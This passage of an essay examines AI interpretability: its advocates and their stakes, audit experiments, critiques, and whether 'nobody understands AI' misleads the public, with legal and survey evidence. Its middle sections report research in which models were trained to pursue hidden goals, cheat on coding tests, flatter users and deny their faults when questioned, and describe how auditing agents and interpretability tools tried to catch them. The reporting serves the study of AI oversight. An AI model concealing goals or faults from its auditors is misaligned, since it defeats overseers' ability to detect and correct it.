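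The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* is a policy memo aimed at officials who want to use AI in defence and intelligence. Its author, a policy fellow, hopes that interpretability will help developers correct outdated facts in a model, remove secrets it has memorised and block jailbreaks. The memo has three recommendations:

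1. The government should make interpretability a strategic priority in its research plan, and Congress should fund it.
2. Agencies should sign agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for weaknesses in AI systems and study their causes.
3. Agencies buying AI for high-stakes work should prefer systems that are more interpretable.

The last recommendation requires a ranking of systems by how interpretable they are, which the author admits would be hard to produce. Without a good ranking, officials might reward the companies that publish the most research instead of those whose models people understand best. The memo also presents Amodei's bet of 5 to 10 years as something that "AI companies project", though he is the only source it cites.

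Yudkowsky and Soares also support the research, although they doubt it will arrive in time. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they recall telling a major foundation about a decade ago that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to. They thought a funder could judge this work more easily than their own. They would still give that advice, but they guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be.

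Most of these advocates have a stake in the research:

| Advocate | Stake |
| --- | --- |
| Amodei | His company employs interpretability researchers, hopes to profit from their work and invests in interpretability startups |
| David Bau | Directs NDIF, which he asks the government to fund |
| Tom McGrath | Co-founded Goodfire, a company that develops and applies interpretability methods |
| Sarah Schwettmann | Co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that audits models under contract to labs and governments |
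| Yudkowsky and Soares | No obvious financial stake, but they have friends at Transluce |

The advocates aren't independent of each other either. McGrath gave feedback on a draft of Amodei's essay. The Federation's memo cites both Amodei and Bau, and its author thanks Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, two of the researchers who wrote the survey of open problems. These ties don't make their argument wrong, since people who know a field well usually work in it, but they are a good reason to look at how the methods perform in tests.

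### A fault planted on purpose

Amodei's main evidence that interpretability can find real problems is an experiment at Anthropic, described in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a version of Claude a list of 52 supposed biases in the networks that score answers during training, including an invented preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. They trained Claude to seek high scores even when this wasn't what the user wanted, and then to conceal that goal when questioned.

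Four teams tried to discover the model's goal. Three had the model's parameters and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed despite extensive efforts.

Interpretability's contribution is harder to determine. Researchers found features that became active when the model was considering its secret goal, even during innocent conversations. But the winning teams could examine both the parameters and the training data, so the comparison with the fourth team doesn't show which kind of access mattered. Another successful technique didn't involve looking inside the model. Claude had learned to hide the goal when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed it when researchers made it write the user's next message instead.

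People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the results may somewhat overstate the agents' ability.

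### Fifty-six faulty models

One planted fault can't show whether a method works in general. In *AuditBench*, a much larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 faults each, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They used two methods to teach the fault and two to teach the model not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

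With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the faulty model then continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Interpretability tools made a clear improvement only on the easiest group of models:

| How the model learned the fault | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of interpretability tools |
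| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents describing the fault | Copying good denials | +6.7 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Copying good denials | Almost none |
| Documents describing the fault | Copying denials, with confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Copying denials, with confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

A tool can hinder an investigator by producing false leads. One tool added a pattern associated with honesty to a model's activations, and the model often confessed to faults it didn't have. The agent's success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. Agents also failed to follow up good evidence. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the active features included one for the format of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

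The tools sometimes helped a lot. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation whenever a user mentioned a specific law. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, in 8 when it could see the model's features, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in English. But it also succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two tools that didn't look inside the model.

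These results are credible partly because several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has strong reasons to want interpretability to succeed. But they aren't conclusive. The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same clues. The faults were also artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to create them may leave traces that are easier to find than those of a problem that developed naturally.

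### Whether interpretability can find deception

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (May 2025), Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued against a view he had once held. The view was that looking inside a deceptive AI is the reliable way to catch it, because it can tell people whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda first presented the post as a reply to the idea that interpretability is the *only* reliable way. After rereading Amodei's essay, he added a correction because Amodei doesn't explicitly say that.

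Nanda thinks people notice the flaws in behavioural tests and forget that interpretability has flaws just as serious. The tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Proving that something is absent is also very hard, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model someone would have to understand to be sure: "90%? 99%? 99.99%?" If the figure refers to parameters, understanding 99.99% of Trinity Large would still leave 40 million parameters unexplained.

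One commenter replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Another objected that explanations so far had accounted for at most about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they covered. Nanda added that something harmful could be hidden in the part researchers thought they understood, for example in the exact values of the activations. The first commenter's idea is right in principle, but nobody is close to being able to use it.

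Nanda doubts that any known method, including behavioural tests, can be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He recommends combining many imperfect methods, such as reading models' written reasoning, setting traps for them, and questioning several copies separately to see whether their answers agree.

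A mediocre method can be very useful in such a combination if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten and interpretability misses half. If the misses are independent, both methods miss only one dangerous model in twenty (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05), so adding the weaker method halves the share of dangerous models missed. If interpretability catches only models that the tests already catch, it adds nothing. Whether interpretability finds faults that the other methods miss therefore matters more than which method does best on average in AuditBench.

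Another comment on Nanda's post gives some reason to expect that it will. Companies work harder to make commercial models say the right things than researchers do with test models. A commercial model's answers may therefore reveal less about it than AuditBench suggests, and its activations may be relatively more informative.

Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced a later interview with Nanda by describing the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Nanda said in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that this doesn't justify massive cuts. He no longer thinks interpretability can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't think anything else can either. He has also come to value probes, the small programs that researchers used to detect look-ahead in Leela, and told 80,000 Hours that they are "really boring" but work.

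### The "misguided quest"

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott are more dismissive in their AI Frontiers article. They write that an advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation were possible, the model probably wouldn't have needed to be so big. A summary also tends to leave out rare cases, where the dangers often are.

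Hendrycks and Hiscott review the field's record and call the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Researchers once made maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but a 2020 paper found that some of these maps hardly changed when layers of the network were set to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different collection of text. Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that its Chinchilla model used for one task, but the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

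The argument about size is a good reason not to expect a complete explanation, but many safety questions are narrower. For example, a developer may need only a yes or no answer about whether a model thinks it is being tested. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a developer has to think of a narrow question before asking it. "Roughly nonexistent" was too harsh even in May 2025, when Transluce had already traced why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.9. It is harsher now that Anthropic has used interpretability to find that a model it was about to release sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so.

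Hendrycks and Hiscott also promote an alternative, representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them without working out the circuits. Of the related methods that AuditBench tested, one was among the best interpretability tools, and another was the honesty tool that misled the agent. Feature extraction, a main target of their criticism, helped very little overall. The benchmark therefore supports their criticism more strongly than it supports representation engineering.

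Google DeepMind's team had some of the same doubts. In March 2025 it gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, networks that extract features, after they did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. That December the team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole models. Lewis Smith, Nanda and their colleagues wrote that the progress of such work, including their own, had disappointed them, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. The team now starts from a specific safety problem and tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its reasoning.

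*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this will slowly drive out research aimed at understanding. New ways of looking inside models take a lot of resources and have to compete with less demanding methods that don't try to explain anything, so only projects that improve a score will survive. The objection has some merit, because new methods often lose to mature ones. But under the old approach, researchers could produce explanations for years without finding out whether they were useful.

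Some researchers are still pursuing the ambitious version. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hope to detect structure as training adds it to a model, then use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. They wouldn't need to observe a failure, or to run the hundreds of millions of failure-free tests it can take to show that failures are rare enough.

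In the last step of the plan, developers would train the model to lower the estimated risk. That is close to what Amodei warns against, because if the estimate misses some kinds of faults, training could shift the model's faults toward those kinds. The plan therefore needs an estimate that stays accurate while developers train the model to lower it. Winer presents the plan as a hope, and the researchers are still working on the parts it requires.

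### The 2027 goal

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of early December 2026, it is difficult to say how close the company is, partly because the goal has no obvious measure. Nobody knows how many problems a commercial model has, so researchers can't tell whether a method has found most of them. They know the total only when they plant the faults themselves, as they did in AuditBench, where interpretability tools were neither reliable nor the best way to find them.

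Anthropic later set more modest targets. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists one from February 2026, which was to use interpretability in the company's checks on new models by 1 October, aiming for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of these checks but only moderate confidence in the parts that involved interpretability. It also warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release, in which case the results would come too late to justify a delay.

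Anthropic retired that goal and several other commitments under it on 19 October, to think about which alignment goals are most useful. It reports in the roadmap that interpretability has become an important part of its checks and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include interpretability evidence. It also admits that it tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended. Anthropic now uses interpretability routinely, which is progress, but it hasn't reported that the method detects most problems.

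Evan Hubinger's remark in September 2026 is more revealing than the roadmap. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that auditing models was starting to get really hard and that Anthropic would need new techniques, such as interpretability, to keep up. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he had called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said his worries were about later ones, and his 2026 remark didn't announce that the models had turned out badly. But 17 months after Amodei's essay, Hubinger, who was in charge of stress-testing Anthropic's safety methods, still described interpretability as something the company would need. This supports Amodei's case for the research but counts against his hope of having it ready by 2027.

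AI capabilities, the other side in his race, have kept closer to schedule. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Those systems could also work on interpretability. Nanda is otherwise pessimistic, but he doesn't feel able to predict what a datacentre full of automated interpretability researchers would discover. However, Anthropic would then be relying on models it can't yet check to develop the methods for checking them.

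## Whether the claim misleads the public

A true statement can still mislead, and some critics object to the claim's effects as much as to its accuracy. They say it makes AI products sound more powerful than they are and excuses companies for the harm those products do. They also say the public takes it to mean something much stronger than researchers intend.

### The model that learned Bengali

The best-known case comes from the *60 Minutes* programme in which Pichai called an aspect of AI a black box. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator said that a Google program had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know." James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali." CBS put Pichai's remark straight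 after this, so viewers had good reason to think that nobody knew how the program had learned Bengali.

Google had published the answer a year earlier. The program was a language model called PaLM, and Google's paper about it listed Bengali in the training data. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her in 2021, pointed this out on Twitter. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up only 0.026% of the data, but The Daily Beast put that at roughly 194 million tokens. Even if every Bengali word took four tokens, that would be nearly 50 million words, enough to fill about 500 novels.

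Google's spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never said otherwise. PaLM had been trained to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but according to Post it had not been trained to translate or answer questions. Pichai drew a similar distinction at a Google conference in 2022, saying that PaLM had never seen the same sentences in both Bengali and English. That distinction is more interesting than what CBS broadcast. Mitchell said that a model trained on Bengali will easily switch to Bengali when prompted in it, which explains why PaLM could respond in Bengali but not how it could translate.

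Part of the translation also had an ordinary explanation. A month after the broadcast, Eleftheria Briakou and two colleagues at Google reported that PaLM's training data unintentionally included more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, across at least 44 languages. In small experiments, such pairs made models substantially better at translating, though the effect shrank as the models got larger. How a network connects two languages remains unexplained, but researchers have made a start. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features for the same question in English, French or Chinese.

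The narrator spoke the false sentence in the broadcast. Neither Manyika nor Pichai said on air that PaLM had seen no Bengali. Yet Al-Sibai, in *Google Surprised When Experimental AI Learns Language It Was Never Trained On*, wrote that Manyika had "admitted" this, and compared the program to "a human possessed". Quartz also credited Manyika with the story that the system had taught itself Bengali. In the same programme, Manyika had told Pelley that Google's chatbot only predicts likely next words, and that "There's nobody there", so he probably wasn't trying to make viewers believe in magic.

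Manyika did exaggerate, though. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Google seems to have left the broadcast uncorrected until critics complained. NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI* (2026) reported that the clip went viral again in early 2026, during a debate about whether AI is sentient.

### Does mystery sell?

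Mitchell wrote that belief in "magic" properties "serves Google's PR goals". Guest and colleagues bring the same charge against the whole AI industry.

Some evidence supports them. The marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who know less about AI are typically more willing to use it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, and their willingness did not come from thinking it more capable or more ethical. The researchers warned that explaining AI to customers could make it less appealing.

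But Tully and colleagues studied what people know about AI, not what they have heard about whether its makers understand it, and "nobody understands this" could easily put a customer off. The effect probably depends on the customer. Someone who wants help with a birthday poem may enjoy the mystery, while a bank that has to explain its decisions may stay away.

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) makes a more careful version of the charge. The title is their name for talking about deep learning as magical and beyond current science, yet also uncannily accurate about people. They quote several researchers who admit to lacking explanations, and they don't dispute this. They object to combining mystery with claims of superhuman accuracy, because doing so places a system above criticism.

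One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a 2018 study in which two Stanford researchers used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. The network was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. The researchers wrote that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford complain that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation.

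In the same year, Mitchell and two colleagues surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed, on average, in how often they wore glasses, make-up or beards. They also noticed that the two groups tended to hold the camera at different angles. These differences offered a less mysterious explanation, because a network could pick them all up from dating photographs without detecting anything hidden in the face.

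This gives a usable test for advertising. "We can't fully explain our model" is an admission, but adding "and it sees what no human can" makes it a sales pitch, even if both claims are true. The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development failed the test, although its purpose was the opposite of advertising, because it described "powerful digital minds" that no one can understand. Zakai agrees that nobody understands how these models work but says sceptics are right to scoff at that phrase.

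Even if making AI seem mysterious helps sell it, that has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Yudkowsky has made the claim for years in the hope of stopping AI development altogether.

### What nobody knows and what companies won't say

Campolo and Crawford also argue that mystery protects the people who build these systems, who can ask, "how could we have known?" Whether that is a fair excuse depends on what they didn't know. The Bengali story mixed up questions a company could answer in an afternoon with questions nobody could answer.

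| Question about a model | Who could answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Was there Bengali in the training data? | The company, by searching the data |
| How well does it translate Bengali? | The company, by testing it |
| What did safety tests find before release? | The company, from its records |
| What procedure does it use to translate? | Nobody in full, though researchers can explain parts |

Google had published the answer to the first question, but OpenAI had recently stopped publishing such details. Its technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. A company may have good reasons to keep these details secret, but a spokesperson shouldn't present the resulting public ignorance as a limit of science.

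Secrecy about training data also makes a model's abilities seem mysterious. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, highlighted this point from Bender's blog post about the programme. Bender wrote that if a company creates ignorance about the training data, "of course system performance will be surprising." Someone who doesn't know that a model has seen thousands of exam papers will be surprised when it passes an exam.

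A company can also be ignorant about its own model because it hasn't investigated. Mitchell suspected that Google's executives really didn't know how PaLM had learned Bengali, and said they were "incentivised not to understand". She had no direct evidence of their state of mind. But a company that could easily find something out and doesn't has a much weaker excuse than one that faces an unsolved scientific problem.

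Bender also disliked Pichai's comparison with the human mind. According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, she called it a "rhetorical sleight of hand" because companies don't turn humans loose on society. Companies do employ humans, though, and the comparison then works against Pichai. An employer can't read its drivers' minds, but it usually has to pay if one of them runs somebody over while making a delivery.

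### Ignorance in court

Whether a company can avoid paying damages by saying it didn't understand its model depends on the kind of lawsuit. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it should have foreseen, so ignorance can be a good defence. In the English case *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an asbestos cement cover fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. Nobody had known that the cover would react this way, and the employer wasn't liable.

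But a defendant doesn't need to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole open and unattended in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were playing there when a lamp fell in and exploded, and one was badly burned. No one could have expected the explosion. The House of Lords decided for the boy anyway, because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

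Most harm from AI models is more like the harm in the lamp case than in the vat case. Companies have said for years that their models make things up, can be jailbroken and sometimes do things nobody intended. An injured person's lawyer can quote the chief executive saying so, and the company will struggle to argue that this sort of harm was unforeseeable, even if it couldn't have predicted the particular incident.

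European product liability law has a defence that seems to fit AI better. A producer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time wasn't enough for anyone to discover the defect. An English court read this defence narrowly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case brought by more than 100 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no way to screen for it. The judge held that the defence doesn't cover a known risk, even when the producer can't tell which items are affected. AI developers similarly know that models can fail badly but can't find every fault in a given model. Other courts may interpret the defence more broadly.

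American courts can also impose liability without fault for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed applying this rule to advanced AI. Courts consider whether reasonable care could remove the danger, so a company that says nobody can rule out catastrophe, however careful they are, supports part of the case against itself. Courts also consider how common and how valuable the activity is, and AI companies would have good arguments on both points.

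An admission can help a company if it serves as a warning. In 2023 a journalist using ChatGPT got the false answer that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users about such mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the story. Warnings like these about what could go wrong are more useful to users than a statement that nobody understands the model.

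Blaming the machine is a poor defense. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement discounts, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay.

So admitting ignorance is more likely to increase a company's liability than to reduce it. The ignorance itself can still protect the company where the injured person has to prove what went wrong, a problem that Europe's new liability rules address. Bender's worry about regulation is probably better founded than a worry about the courts. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious "emergent" properties makes it harder to write appropriate rules. Legislators, unlike judges, seldom hear opposing lawyers argue over what a company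 could have known.

### What people already believe

Defenders of the claim say it corrects a common mistake. Ruthenis (2023), in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, argues that people familiar with the field know how little anyone understands, but most others don't. If people are comfortable with AI because they assume it is ordinary software that programmers can read and repair, they need to hear that it isn't. A short public statement also has to leave something out. Ruthenis's title leaves out a good deal, since the post later says that researchers have "some guesses" and some hard-won insights.

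Many people do hold the mistaken belief. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Respondents chose among several explanations of how AI learns to write and what it does when someone asks a question:

| Question | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
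| | Programmers wrote down rules | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when asked something? | It guesses the next words from learned patterns (correct) | 28% |
| | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

On the first question, 56% thought people had supplied either the rules or the answers. Only 27% of regular AI users got the second question right, so using AI didn't seem to help much. Some of the 45% who chose the database may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web, as many now do. But the survey supports Ruthenis fairly well, since most people don't picture AI as containing a learned algorithm that anyone could fail to understand.

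People also overrate their own knowledge of AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 5,154 American adults were asked in the summer of 2026 to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would achieve, yet 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Daily users averaged 49%, and 82% of them said they understood the basics.

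University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agree that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do." This result is harder to interpret, since someone might agree because they think programmers wrote every step, or just because a chatbot responds only when prompted.

None of these surveys asked whether developers understand their models. People who think programmers wrote the rules presumably also think the programmers understand them, but that is an inference.

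### What people hear

The claim may not correct the mistake it is aimed at. Suppose a man who thinks programmers wrote ChatGPT's rules hears that nobody understands how it works. He could conclude that nobody wrote the rules, which is what the speaker wants. But he could also keep his old belief and conclude that the programmers have lost track of their own code or don't know what they are doing. He can't tell from the claim which conclusion is right, because it leaves out that training produced the procedure and no person wrote it.

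Others may conclude that the model could be conscious. Zakai has heard AI enthusiasts make this argument, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 838 members of the American public on how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024. The median answer was 5%, compared with 1% among 582 AI researchers. So most people weren't convinced, although the claim had been in the news for more than a year. But the answers depend heavily on the question. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming reported in 2024 that two-thirds of 300 Americans saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious.

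No published experiment appears to test how the wording of this claim changes what people believe. The closest experiments tested other messages about AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI more than talk of extinction does. AI Impacts showed arguments for AI risk to about 570 people. When the arguments came without counterarguments, people's estimates of the risk rose by 1.3% on average, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a summary written by a language model. If the summary is right, a single sentence about developers' ignorance probably doesn't change many minds about the danger. It could still change what people think about engineers,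 which these studies didn't measure.

Researchers could test directly, at little expense, whether the claim misleads people. They could show one group "nobody understands how AI works", a second group a more exact sentence, and a third group nothing, then ask everyone whether people wrote the rules that a chatbot follows, whether engineers know how they trained it, and whether it might be conscious. A good wording would make more people answer no to the first question without changing their answers to the other two. Until somebody runs this experiment, the charge that the claim misleads people and the defence that it corrects them are both guesses.

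### Short wordings that are accurate

Speakers don't need to wait for the experiment, because accurate wordings aren't much longer. Zakai says people understand the goals of neural networks and the maths inside them, but not "the algorithms in the middle." Gyges separates the maths for making a network, which people understand, from what training produces. Both wordings work well for listeners who know what an algorithm or a neural network is. For everyone else, a speaker could say that people wrote the program that trains the model, but nobody wrote the procedure the model learned, and researchers have worked out only parts of that procedure.

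Other common wordings also have short replacements, which depend on what the speaker means:

| Common wording | More accurate wording |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody understands how AI works | AI's builders can explain only parts of how it works |
| The company doesn't know why its AI did that | The company can't fully explain why its AI did that |
| AI is a black box (no access) | The company won't let outsiders inspect its model |
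| AI is a black box (no explanation) | Even people who can inspect the model can't fully explain it |
| It taught itself Bengali | It picked up Bengali from text in its training data |

All of these would fit in a headline. The first is the most likely to go out of date, so it is worth adding a year, as Bowman did in 2023. "Only parts" will be too pessimistic if researchers learn to explain much more of a model, and may be too generous if new models become harder to explain.
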